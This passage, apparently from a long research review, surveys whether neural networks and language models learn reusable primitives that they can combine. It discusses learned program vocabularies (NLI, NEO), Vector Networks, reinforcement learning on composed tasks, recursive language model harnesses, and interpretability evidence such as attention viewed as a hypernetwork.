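3. Training compares the result with the correct output for a pair that the encoder did not receive, then adjusts the encoder and interpreter together. A small penalty on the number of different tokens in use encourages reuse.

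Choosing one token outright would block the gradients that training needs. NLI therefore starts with a blend of tokens and gradually sharpens it, using a method called Gumbel-softmax. If token $k$ has score $l_k$ and $g_k$ is random noise, its share of the blend is

$$z_k = \frac{\exp\big((l_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((l_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Training lowers the temperature $\tau$ from 8 to 0.5. Without the noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would get shares of 53% and 47% at the start, and 88% and 12% at the end.

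The interpreter sharpens its intermediate results in the same way, so each step passes on something close to an ordinary sequence of symbols. This should help with the problem Csordás and colleagues found in CTL++, where a network represented the same symbol in two different ways.

At test time, NLI searches for a program that fits the examples. The search uses gradients, as in the latent program network, but in NLI they adjust the choice of token at every position. To avoid getting stuck, the search starts from at least 1,024 noisy versions of the encoder's guess and takes 100 steps from each.

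### Three tests of the learned vocabulary

The table gives accuracy on the three kinds of new function in NLI's own benchmark. Every model in the table scored at least 99% on functions like those in training.

| Model | Larger shifts than trained | Smaller shifts than trained | Compositions of primitives trained alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Latent program network, with search | 3% | 0% | 29% |
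| The same, with discrete tokens | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| NLI, no search | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| NLI, random search | 10% | 0% | 23% |
| NLI, gradient search | 99% | 100% | 91% |

NLI's encoder was no better than the other models at inferring a program for a new function. The latent program network that used discrete tokens still failed, so the tokens alone didn't help much. NLI needed the tokens, the step-by-step interpreter and the search together. When Macfarlane and his colleagues removed the step-by-step execution, or made the program or the intermediate results continuous, accuracy on new functions fell from 97% to between 1% and 5%.

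The result on larger shifts is good evidence of reuse, because the learned programs are readable. Token 231 shifts a sequence by one place and token 476 shifts it by two. For a shift of eight, which was not in training, the search found a program that uses token 231 four times and token 476 twice.

I find the perfect score on smaller shifts harder to interpret. Training covered shifts of seven, eight and nine places, and the test used shifts of one, two and three. NLI may have extracted a small shift from the training shifts, but it could also have passed by chaining whole functions from training. The sequences have 20 symbols and wrap around, so three shifts of seven move everything 21 places, which is the same as moving it one place. Similarly, 7 + 7 + 8 gives a shift of two and 7 + 7 + 9 gives a shift of three. The paper lists the learned tokens only for the test on larger shifts, so we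 can't check which it did. The penalty on different tokens helped in this test but made no difference on larger shifts, which hints that NLI did extract something smaller.

The third test is the most impressive, since most of the networks in earlier sections failed when training never combined two primitives. The composition operator is built into NLI, since the interpreter can only apply one token after another, but the network still had to learn the primitives and find the right ones from examples of their combined effect.

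NLI also did well on DeepCoder, a benchmark of short programs that process lists of numbers. It was competitive with the method from *ExeDec*, even though that method trains on the programs themselves and NLI had only inputs and outputs. NLI beat the latent program network on longer programs and new mixtures of operations. But it did worse than that network when the test reversed the usual order of operations or extended what an operation could do, so a vocabulary did not help in every case.

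### Adding up pieces of weights

The reusable parts can also be pieces of a network's weights. Pokel and Grewe (2026), in *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks*, give each layer a library of very simple weight matrices, each the product of two vectors. For every input, the network searches for a small set of them to combine:

$$W(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, u_i s_i^\top,$$

where most of the coefficients $g_i$ are zero. Schug's hypernetworks also add up modules, but they choose the mixture once per task.

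Pokel and Grewe trained networks to reproduce curves from four families, including sine waves and bell-shaped bumps. Each training curve came from one family. The linear test used sums, such as a sine plus a cosine, and the nonlinear test used nested functions, such as the sine of a cosine. The table gives the average squared error. Mamba is a sequence model that updates a running summary as it reads its input, and an autoencoder compresses its input and is trained to reconstruct it.

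| Network | Trained families | Sums | Nested functions | Nested functions, last quarter hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Network, three layers | 0.00010 | 0.00017 | 0.0042 | 0.39 |
| Transformer | 0.00002 | 0.00027 | 0.0015 | 1.48 |
| Mamba | 0.00002 | 0.00031 | 0.0008 | 1.76 |
| Autoencoder, three layers | 0.00019 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 1.49 |

The transformer and Mamba reproduced nested functions more accurately than the Vector Network. Pokel and Grewe argue that this is weak evidence of compositional structure, because the input contains the whole curve and a strong sequence model can simply preserve it. So they hid part of each curve and tested how well the networks filled it in. On this task, the Vector Network was more accurate than the other two.

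They are right about reconstruction, but the harder test, predicting hidden parts, also has problems. The Vector Network's error on hidden parts was lower for nested functions (0.39) than for the families it had trained on (0.55), which is odd if it was recombining what it had learned about those families. It also refined its guess about the hidden part over five rounds, while the other networks received zeros in its place and had to answer in one step. Most importantly, the Vector Network builds its output by adding up learned shapes, and with enough shapes it can approximate the curve of a nested function without applying one function to the result of another.

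An experiment on moving bodies gives better support. Pokel and Grewe trained networks on systems with a single force, such as gravity or drag, then tested them on systems with several forces at once. The Vector Network had the lowest error. Forces combine by addition, so this is evidence of recombination by addition.

### Explaining the examples but failing the query

NLI trains on groups of examples that share a function. Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, trained without that help, on separate before-and-after pairs. Their model, NEO, compares the current state with the target, picks an operation from a learned vocabulary, applies it and repeats. Training favours short programs by multiplying the error after $k$ steps by $\lambda^k$.

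In a grid world, training covered a third of the possible programs of up to three moves. NEO inferred a program from one before-and-after pair, then applied it to a new starting position. It was right 93% of the time for held-out programs and 85% for longer ones. It also learned moves that had appeared only as parts of longer programs. A model that encoded each change as one continuous vector reproduced 43% of the held-out pairs, but its vectors never worked on a new position. The encoder has access to the answer, so the vector can store the answer instead of the function.

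The order of the steps hardly matters in this grid world, since up then left usually ends in the same place as left then up. The *BabyTheorist* benchmark (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) is more demanding. Its programs can rotate, flip, recolour or move coloured objects, and it has eight levels of increasing difficulty. A model trains on 250,000 separate pairs per level. In each test task, it gets two to five example pairs made by one hidden program and must apply the same program to a query. It must score 80% to reach the next level. Only NEO passed the first level, and only with a single object on the grid.

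The next table covers the easiest tasks, with one object and one primitive.

| Model | Explained every example | Query correct | Explained every example but failed the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer fine-tuned on the examples | 99.9% | 13.1% | 86.9% |
| One continuous vector per function | 34.7% | 26.2% | 23.5% |
| One discrete symbol per function | 74.0% | 75.5% | 8.5% |
| NEO | 97.5% | 96.5% | 2.4% |

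These tasks involve no composition, so the failures mean that the models had not learned a reusable version of even one operation. For example, a model might learn a way of flipping an object that fits both examples but uses the wrong axis on the query. Searching for a better vector did not solve this, since it corrected 3.8% of the queries but made wrong another 3.4% that had been right.

NEO's low failure rate is some evidence for a learned vocabulary. Its operations were mostly reusable on single objects, and it solved 88% of two-step tasks. But with two objects on the grid, it answered only 53% of queries correctly, even when it had explained every example. In 25% of the tasks where one primitive should change one object, NEO made the right change to the wrong object. In one such task, the program changed the first object in reading order. That object was also the rightmost in both examples,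 and NEO changed the rightmost object in the query. It's not clear that training could have taught NEO to distinguish the two rules, because any single pair in which the changed object is both first and rightmost fits both.

Some of NEO's operations also depended on the steps before them. In one example, NEO rotated an object correctly but then moved it three cells instead of four. When Baek and colleagues converted the intermediate state into a picture and back before the second step, NEO moved the object correctly. The same conversion made other correct answers wrong, so it was not a general fix.

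Another learner was given the true operations and a program to execute them, to test how much of the difficulty lies in discovering the operations. It passed all eight levels of the simplest version but failed the first level of the hardest, which has three objects and more ways to select them. Discovering operations is therefore a large part of the problem with single objects, and choosing where to apply them is a separate difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general language model with no training on the pairs, scored between 51% and 64% on the first level.

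### What the designer still supplies

All of these learned vocabularies depend on design choices. NLI learns its tokens' meanings in training, but its design requires programs to run in order, without branches, and doesn't let tokens take arguments, so "add 3" and "add 4" can't share a token that takes the number as an argument. In NEO, the preference for short programs had to be set carefully. When Baek and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 1.2 in a version with 36 symbols, the share of true moves in its vocabulary fell from 100% to 21%, and accuracy on held-out programs fell from 98% to 16%. NEO also needed a penalty that kept intermediate states realistic, and it learned nothing useful without one.

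Search also takes a lot of computation. For each new composition, NLI took 100 steps from each of 8,192 starting points, or about 820,000 steps to identify one short program. Vector Networks are much slower than ordinary networks because they search for a new mixture on every input.

The successes so far come from small artificial settings, such as sequences of 20 symbols, grids with one object and a handful of curves. The closest to a realistic test is library learning in mathematics, using language models that already have a broad knowledge of code and proofs. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two such systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, which collect proven lemmas and Python functions for later use. Both were reported to improve accuracy, but they almost never reused what they had collected. The gains seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes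 and choosing answers that several attempts agreed on. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked more closely at LEGO-Prover and concluded that its lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. These systems used older language models, and a stronger one might write more general lemmas, but showing this would require counting how often the model reused them as well as measuring its accuracy.

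## Do language models combine the skills they have?

A language model has to work out which of its skills a task needs and how to combine them, because it has no separate vocabulary of operations like NLI's and no interpreter that forces it to run them in order. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this from examples in the prompt, and whether further training teaches them to.

### Examples in the prompt

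*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on nine tasks that each combine two simple ones. In one of the nine, a star before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". The model has to infer both rules from examples.

| Type of example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
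| Swap | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |
| Query | `* Rich Humble #` | Proud Poor (the correct answer) |

More examples of the combined task improved accuracy, but more examples of the simple tasks usually reduced it. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of examples of each simple task from 2 to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B fell by 7.5%.

The wrong answers suggest why. Models often carried out only one of the two operations, and they gave only the opposites more often when the prompt contained more examples of opposites. The query begins with a star, as those examples do, so the models were probably matching the query to similar examples and copying their rule. When Liu and colleagues used different symbols in the combined examples and the query, the number of simple examples made little difference. Wang and colleagues' small transformers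 also tended to apply one familiar function instead of combining two.

Showing the intermediate result in the combined examples did not reliably help. For `* Grow Respect #`, one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as its first step. It should then have swapped the words, but it applied both operations and ended with "Respect Grow".

Liu and colleagues had more success when they labelled each example with the steps of the combined task it covered. An example of opposites was written as "Step 1: `* Dry Lie`, Step 2: Wet Stand, Step 3: ???", and an example of swapping had the question marks at step 1. With 30 examples of each simple task and two of the combined task, 11 of the 12 models did better with these labels than with the plain prompts. Mistral 8x7B's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 87.5%, whereas showing intermediate results in the combined examples without step labels raised it to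 only 77.6%.

They also proved that such labels can help in principle. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step is one of $|H|$ operations. A learner that treats the task as a single function can, with probability $1-\delta$, keep its error below $\varepsilon$ after

$$\frac{T\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples of the whole task. If the learner knows which step each example illustrates, it can identify every step exactly from

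$$\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(T/\delta)}{\varepsilon_0}$$

examples per step, where any two operations differ on more than a share $\varepsilon_0$ of inputs. With 100 operations, five steps, 95% confidence and both $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon_0$ at 0.1, the first formula gives about 260 and the second about 92. The second figure is for each step, so the total is no smaller, but the same examples can serve every composition that contains that step.

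Whoever writes the labels must already know the order of the steps, which is part of what the model was supposed to infer. Even in the plain results, ten of the 12 models scored between 56% and 81% with only two combined examples, so they could often compose the two skills. None of the models was among the strongest available, and a stronger one might not confuse the examples in this way.

### Learning to compose by trial and error

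In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the model more likely to respond in the ways that succeeded, without requiring worked solutions. Researchers disagree about whether this method can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that language models can combine skills they already have. They wrote 25 string functions with meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "tihess" into "tihes". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages.

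1. The model solved problems with one function each while it could read the function's definition. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions and trained the model on what was left, so it had to learn what each name stood for.
2. The model practised on names alone, such as func_2(func_16(x)). Yuan and colleagues split the functions into two sets, trained on one and tested on compositions from the other. The model therefore knew every function in the test but had not practised combining those functions in this stage.

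They compared reinforcement learning with rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own correct attempts.

| Second stage | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning, pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If it had applied one function after another with independent errors, it would have got about 81% of pairs right. But on problems with three functions, it ignored the composition in more than half of its answers, for example by working out only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never did this, and most of its remaining mistakes were in carrying out a single function.

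Accuracy still fell faster than it would if errors were independent. In that case, 64% on pairs would imply 80% per function and 51% on three functions, but accuracy on three was 27%. Part of the gap may come from longer strings, since some of the functions double or repeat their input.

Yuan and colleagues found that, on problems with five functions, the advantage of the model trained with reinforcement learning grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, its advantage shrank as they allowed more attempts. This smaller advantage fits critics' earlier argument that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at finding answers it could already reach with enough attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report a result similar to the five-function one in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*,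 using a transformer whose entire pretraining distribution they knew. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

Yuan and colleagues also tested transfer to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basic skills of both tasks in the first stage solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to 20%, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. In both cases, the reinforcement learning included no Countdown puzzles. A model without the basic Countdown training failed completely.

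This is a surprising amount of transfer, but a Countdown player has to search for the operations to use. The transfer may therefore have come from a general habit of working through every step, and it was limited, since accuracy with four numbers was only about 6%.

### Other experiments with composed training

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a result that seems to contradict Yuan's. They used arithmetic with 11 numbers under scrambled names, so that a model could not rely on sums it had memorised. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on worked solutions to single problems, then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, in which later problems use earlier answers. The model did not improve,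 but when the worked solutions also included chains of two, reinforcement learning brought large gains on the longer chains.

Other experiments by Krishnamurthy and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning builds on what a model can already do. A solver can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the result, and each method suits one type of problem. They trained separate models on forward solutions, backward solutions and a mixture. All three started with similar accuracy on easy problems. After reinforcement learning on harder ones, the forward model scored 58.3%, the backward model 50.8% and the mixed model 95.7%. The mixed model had learned to use the right method for each problem, but the other two did not learn the method missing from their training solutions.

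*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* used 24 of Yuan's string functions and first trained a model on worked solutions to chains of three functions. The model got 4.8% of unseen chains of four right. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and the same amount of reinforcement learning on chains of three raised it to 42.6%.

In another experiment, the researchers removed eight functions from the reinforcement learning data, and accuracy on chains containing those functions fell. Adding back problems that used each function alone helped little with longer chains, but adding back compositions that included the functions largely restored accuracy.

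He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same asymmetry with data structures, the ways programs arrange stored information. An atomic problem requires one operation, such as inserting 4 into a list. A compound problem requires several in a row, each acting on the result of the last. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one kind or the other for the same number of steps. Atomic training improved performance on atomic problems but did little for compound ones. Compound training improved performance on compound problems and usually did about as well as atomic training on atomic ones.

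The gap was widest on a task that required working out several branches and then merging them. Every model did the single operations almost perfectly, but the atomically trained model's accuracy on the whole task soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got larger. The compound-trained model did much better, though its accuracy also dropped sharply.

He and colleagues explain part of this with a bound on how often a model fails a task of $T$ steps:

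$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C_T\,\varepsilon_{\text{atom}}, \qquad C_T = \sup_c \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(c)}{q(c)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{atom}}$ is the average error on atomic problems, $q(c)$ is how often situation $c$ occurs in atomic training, and $\mu_t(c)$ is how often it occurs at step $t$ of a compound task that has gone correctly so far. Suppose deleting from a nearly empty list makes up 1% of atomic training but half the steps of a ten-step task. Then $C_T$ is 5/0.01 = 500. A model with an average error of 0.1% might make all its mistakes in that situation, where its error rate would be 10%. Over five such steps, the upper bound on its failure rate is 50%.

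Transfer from compound tasks to atomic ones is easier than the reverse because the first step of a compound task is an atomic problem. If a mistake in that step ruins the final answer, a model that usually gets compound tasks right must usually get the step right too.

He and colleagues report the same pattern in a small test of tool use, where training a model on requests that need one function call did not prepare it for requests that need several. However, the calls are parallel, so none should need another's result, which makes the task closer to doing two things at once than to feeding one function's output into another.

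### An explanation that fits all four

The four experiments differ in two respects that matter: what the model could do before reinforcement learning, and which problems it then practised.

| Study | Composition before reinforcement learning | Practice problems | Effect on compositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | none added | single functions | little |
| Yuan and colleagues | none added | pairs | large |
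| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | none added | chains of 3 to 5 | none |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | chains of 2 | chains of 3 to 5 | large |
| *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* | chains of 3 | single functions | moderate |
| *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* | chains of 3 | chains of 3 | large |
| He and colleagues | none added | single operations | little |
| He and colleagues | none added | sequences | large |

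All the results make sense if reinforcement learning teaches composition only when the model already composes correctly occasionally and the reward depends on whether it does.

The first condition follows from how the training works. The usual method compares a group of attempts at the same problem and gives attempt $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If every attempt fails, no attempt is better than the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. With a success rate of $p$ per attempt, a group of $n$ contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. Yuan and colleagues used groups of 16, so a success rate of 15% would give the model something to learn from in 93% of groups. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used groups of eight. If their model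 solved one chain in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups would contain a success.

The second condition explains why single functions are poor practice. A model can earn full reward on them without ever reading a nested expression correctly. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* combines both conditions in a proof. Suppose a useful step appears in a share $p$ of attempts, and attempts succeed with probability $r_1$ when they include it and $r_0$ when they don't. Among successful attempts, its share is higher by

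$$\frac{p(1-p)(r_1-r_0)}{p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_0}.$$

If a model reads the nesting correctly in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 5% of the time, then 57% of the successful attempts include a correct reading. Training on the successes therefore makes correct reading more common. If the model never reads the nesting correctly, or if doing so makes no difference to the reward, the formula gives no increase.

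Yuan's model evidently met the first condition, since its first-stage version solved many pairs when given enough attempts. The notation may have helped, because nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)) are ordinary Python and were probably common in pretraining. Krishnamurthy's model was smaller and had gone through its 2,048 worked solutions 20 times, which may have made it less likely to try anything else. It also started reinforcement learning on chains of at least three. Letting it practise chains of two first, as Yuan's model did, would test whether this mattered.

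*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) provides better evidence for the first condition because it varies the starting point on the same task. On chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3%. Supervised training on compositions reached about 40%, and adding reinforcement learning raised this to about 50%, with half as many training tokens as reinforcement learning alone.

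That result also counts against Yuan's stronger claim that reinforcement learning is the key ingredient, since supervised training produced most of the improvement. How much each method contributes may depend on the training examples. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, a model given supervised training on chains of two and three scored 83% on trained chains of three but only 22% on unseen ones. Reinforcement learning raised the score on unseen chains to 55%, a much larger gain than on the trained chains. It worked best when its practice problems did not repeat the compositions in the supervised data. He et al. similarly found that supervised training worked well on problems of familiar size and badly on larger ones.

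Practising skills separately can be enough for a model to combine them if it already knows how to join them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills did not reliably carry over to problems that combine them. But in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model that practised six separate skills for programming simulations could then combine them, which it had almost never managed before. The paper attributes the difference to how the skills combine, since merging two simulation modules mostly involves putting code together, while a mathematical problem may require a new plan.

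### Which compositions come first

The number of steps is a crude measure of difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on Countdown and sorted its solutions by the shape of their expression trees, which record what has to be calculated before what. These three expressions all use four numbers and three operations:

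| Shape | Expression |
|---|---|
| Balanced | (3 + 5) × (9 − 2) = 56 |
| Left-heavy | ((3 + 5) × 7) − 2 = 54 |
| Right-heavy | 70 − (2 × (3 + 5)) = 54 |

The model learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, unbalanced ones. It remained unreliable on right-heavy trees, more so than on other trees of the same depth, possibly because a model writes from left to right. In the left-heavy example it can calculate as it goes, but in the right-heavy one it has to write "70 −" before it has worked out what to subtract.

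Park and colleagues also found that models succeeded with more numbers than in training and with tree shapes that were not in training. Success with new tree shapes is better evidence of composition, because a model could handle more numbers just by continuing a familiar pattern for longer.

The quality of composed examples may matter more than their number. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) trained models to write programs for ARC-style grids. A handful of examples without shortcuts was enough to teach composition, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. In the digit strings at the start, for example, "shift, reverse, shift" gives the same result as a single reverse, so a model trained on that example could learn to reverse and ignore the shifts.

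Ma and Anand also conclude that reinforcement learning preserves this ability but does not extend it to deeper compositions. This conflicts with Yuan's results on three and four functions, and with *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, where models that practised only chains of three improved on longer chains. The two conditions above don't resolve this disagreement, which may come from the difference in tasks.

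Training on composed problems requires a supply of them with answers that a program can check. *Composition-RL* (He and colleagues, 2026) creates such problems by joining existing ones. Fu and Liu change the reward instead in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. They argue that training a model to imitate a correct output symbol by symbol misses the output's overall structure, so they base the reward on the outcome. Judging by Yuan's results, such a reward would do little to help models combine skills if each practice problem required only one skill.

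### When software does the composing

Most people now use language models through a harness, software that decides what text the model receives and carries out the actions specified in its output. A common design gives the model the whole history of its work at every step, so a long task produces a prompt unlike any in training. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied an alternative called the Recursive Language Model (RLM) in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*.

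A recursive language model (RLM) keeps a long input outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment. The main model writes code that can split the input, send each piece to a fresh copy of a language model and combine the answers. For example, to count the questions about places in a list of 10,000 questions, the code could send 50 at a time for labelling and add up the results. Each call is then short and familiar to the model, even if the whole task is not. Zhang and colleagues call this "locally in-distribution".

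Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on short tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the RLM harness, accuracy on the long versions rose along with accuracy on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. Part of the harness's advantage arose because some of the long inputs did not fit in the model's normal context window.

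Another harness, which let the model write code but not call other copies of itself, also handled longer inputs well when a program could do the whole job, such as tracing links in a graph. It did poorly on tasks that required judging each item, such as labelling questions. On those tasks, the RLM combined repetition and counting, which code does well, with judgement, which the language model does well.

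Zhang and colleagues found that the same software harness raised one model's average score on eight harder benchmarks and lowered another's. If the harness alone produced this composition, it should have helped both models, so the result suggests that the composition is at least partly the model's own.

| Model | No harness | RLM harness | RLM, trained on short tasks | RLM, trained on tailored tasks |
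|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 22.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 46.1 | 48.5 | 52.9 |

The model therefore contributes the plan for dividing the task. Training on short tasks did not always improve that plan. It made Qwen3-30B less likely to delegate work to other copies of itself, even though delegating work is the harness's main advantage.

The best system, RLM-27B, reached 58.5, but it had learned to use a good decomposition, which is easier than finding one. For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to find a suitable way to divide the work and to build practice tasks that could be solved the same way. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B on solutions that divided the work this way.

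A final experiment gave the model four tasks in a row, with each correct answer unlocking the next task. RLM-27B solved the individual tasks 97.5% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed about 90% of the sequences, but it completed 55.2% because it worked through all four tasks in one growing history. Zhang and colleagues then trained it to solve one task and pass the rest to a new copy of the whole harness, which raised its completion rate to 77.5%. Suggesting this approach in the prompt, without the training, lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%. The same training lowered the score of Qwen3.8-27B, which had not learned the individual tasks, from 19.3% to 9.9%.

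This is a limited form of composition, since each answer is only a password for the next task, which does not operate on it. But it separates the software's contribution from the model's fairly well. The software gives every task a clean start, and the model has to supply the skills and learn when to hand over.

An RLM's success is therefore good evidence that the model and its harness can compose as a system. When the model writes the code without a hint, it is also evidence that the model can plan a composition. It is weak evidence that the network could carry out the composition alone, because ordinary code stores the intermediate results and passes them on exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn's account easily explains that part, since a program that passes values between functions is a classical symbol system. A milder version of this caution applies to the string experiments, where the model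 can write each intermediate string into its answer and read it back, so a correct answer does not show that the network can hold those results internally.

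## Are reusable primitives found inside networks?

Anyone can read the intermediate steps a language model writes out, but when it answers directly, researchers have to search its vectors and weights for any steps it took.

### Right answers without the expected parts

A network can pass a test on held-out compositions without having learned the parts the test's designers had in mind. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) therefore propose counting a high score as evidence of composition only if the network also generalises on tasks it was not designed for and its internal features work like symbols. This means that it has a fairly small number of features, each of which stands for something and can combine with the others.

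The networks were trained to redraw a picture of a coloured object as it would look after an action. In one version, the action moves the object in one of two directions, and in the other it rotates the object by 90 or 180 degrees. Shape, colour and action have two values each, which makes eight combinations. Training covered one combination and the three that differ from it in a single property. The hardest test used the combination that differs from it in all three properties.

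A perceptron, a convolutional network and a transformer failed on every picture in the hardest test of movement. On an easier test, the convolutional network usually drew the right object but moved it the wrong way, as if it had tied each kind of object to the movement seen in training. A network that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis designed got everything right. It selects an input pixel to copy into each output pixel, and its design favours copying whole rows and columns together.

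Because the last layer only copies, the researchers could trace where each pixel came from. The network had moved blocks of rows and columns, and nothing in the pattern corresponded to the object. When they trained the same design on rotation, it solved some of the easier held-out cases but did not generalise reliably.

A shift of rows and columns works for any shape and colour, so it is arguably a reusable part too. But the designers had largely built it in, and judging by the test score alone, the network would have seemed to have learned about objects and movements. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also suspect that Lake and Baroni's meta-learned network succeeds without composing. They did not examine that network, so the uneven results that Goodale and Mascarenhas got from it are better evidence. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis did not test sequences of actions either, so their experiment concerns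 independent factors rather than functions applied one after another.

### Three standards of evidence

Suppose a network has learned to reverse a string of digits and then shift it, so it turns 4719 into 1749. Researchers could look for a "reverse" part inside the network in three ways, each more demanding than the last.

- **Decoding.** A simple classifier can read the intermediate string, 9174, from one of the middle layers. This shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it.
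- **Intervention.** Someone changes the internal code for 9174 into the code for 9175, and the output changes to 1759. This shows that the later layers use the intermediate string.
- **Reuse.** The same part also does the reversing in other functions, such as "shift, then reverse". Breaking it should harm every function that includes a reversal and spare those that don't.

To count as a primitive here, a part of a network must be shown to be reused across functions, because the network could have a separate copy of "reverse" for each function it was trained on. Redhardt and colleagues' results on perceptrons and image generators are based on decoding.

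### Attention as a hypernetwork

One reason to expect reusable parts in transformers comes from the mathematics of attention, the operation that lets each position in a sequence collect information from the others. A layer usually has several attention heads. For a position $q$ that is collecting information and a position $k$ that supplies it, head $h$ computes a score $a_{h,q,k}$. It transforms the vector $x_k$ with two matrices of its own, weights the result by the score and adds up over all positions. The layer then adds up the heads:

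$$y_q = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W^{\text{out}}_h \sum_k a_{h,q,k}\, W^{\text{value}}_h x_k.$$

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, change the order of the two sums:

$$y_q = \sum_k \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{h,q,k}\, W^{\text{out}}_h W^{\text{value}}_h\Big)\, x_k = \sum_k W_{q,k}\, x_k.$$

The expression in brackets is a linear hypernetwork. The $H$ scores for a pair of positions form a latent code that mixes $H$ fixed matrices into a new matrix, $W_{q,k}$, which processes $x_k$. All pairs share the same fixed matrices.

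For example, suppose a layer has two heads. The first head's matrices leave a pair of numbers unchanged, and the second head's matrices swap them. If $x_k$ is (3, 5), the code (1, 0) gives (3, 5), (0, 1) gives (5, 3), and (0.5, 0.5) gives (4, 4). With only one head, the code is a single number, which can only scale the result.

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every transformer, including one that has memorised its training data. The identity shows that attention could choose and mix reusable operations, but only experiments can show whether trained networks do this. The theorem on summed modules doesn't answer that question either, because it assumes a nonlinear step after the sum, which ordinary attention lacks.

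### Fuzzy logic and Raven's matrices

Schug and colleagues first tested the idea on fuzzy logic, in which truth values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts a value from 1. Each function joins several terms with "or", and each term joins all the variables with "and" after negating some of them. One such function is

$$f(x) = (x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge \neg x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (\neg x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4).$$

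If the inputs are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, the first term is 0.6, the second is 0.1, and the answer is 0.6. Four variables give 16 possible terms and 120 possible pairs of terms. Transformers were trained on some of these pairs and had to infer the others from examples in the prompt.

Given enough examples, the transformers succeeded on held-out combinations, though they did worse when training left out more of them. Schug and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify a function's terms from the latent code at the position that gives the answer. The classifier also worked on functions absent from the transformers' training. The latent code therefore represents a term similarly in new combinations, as one would expect if the network were reusing the same operation.

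All the transformers failed on functions made entirely of terms that were absent from training, even though those terms were built from "and" and "not", which were in every training function. If the networks had learned these two operators separately, the unfamiliar terms would have been new combinations of known primitives. Instead, the networks seem to have learned each whole term as a single reusable unit.

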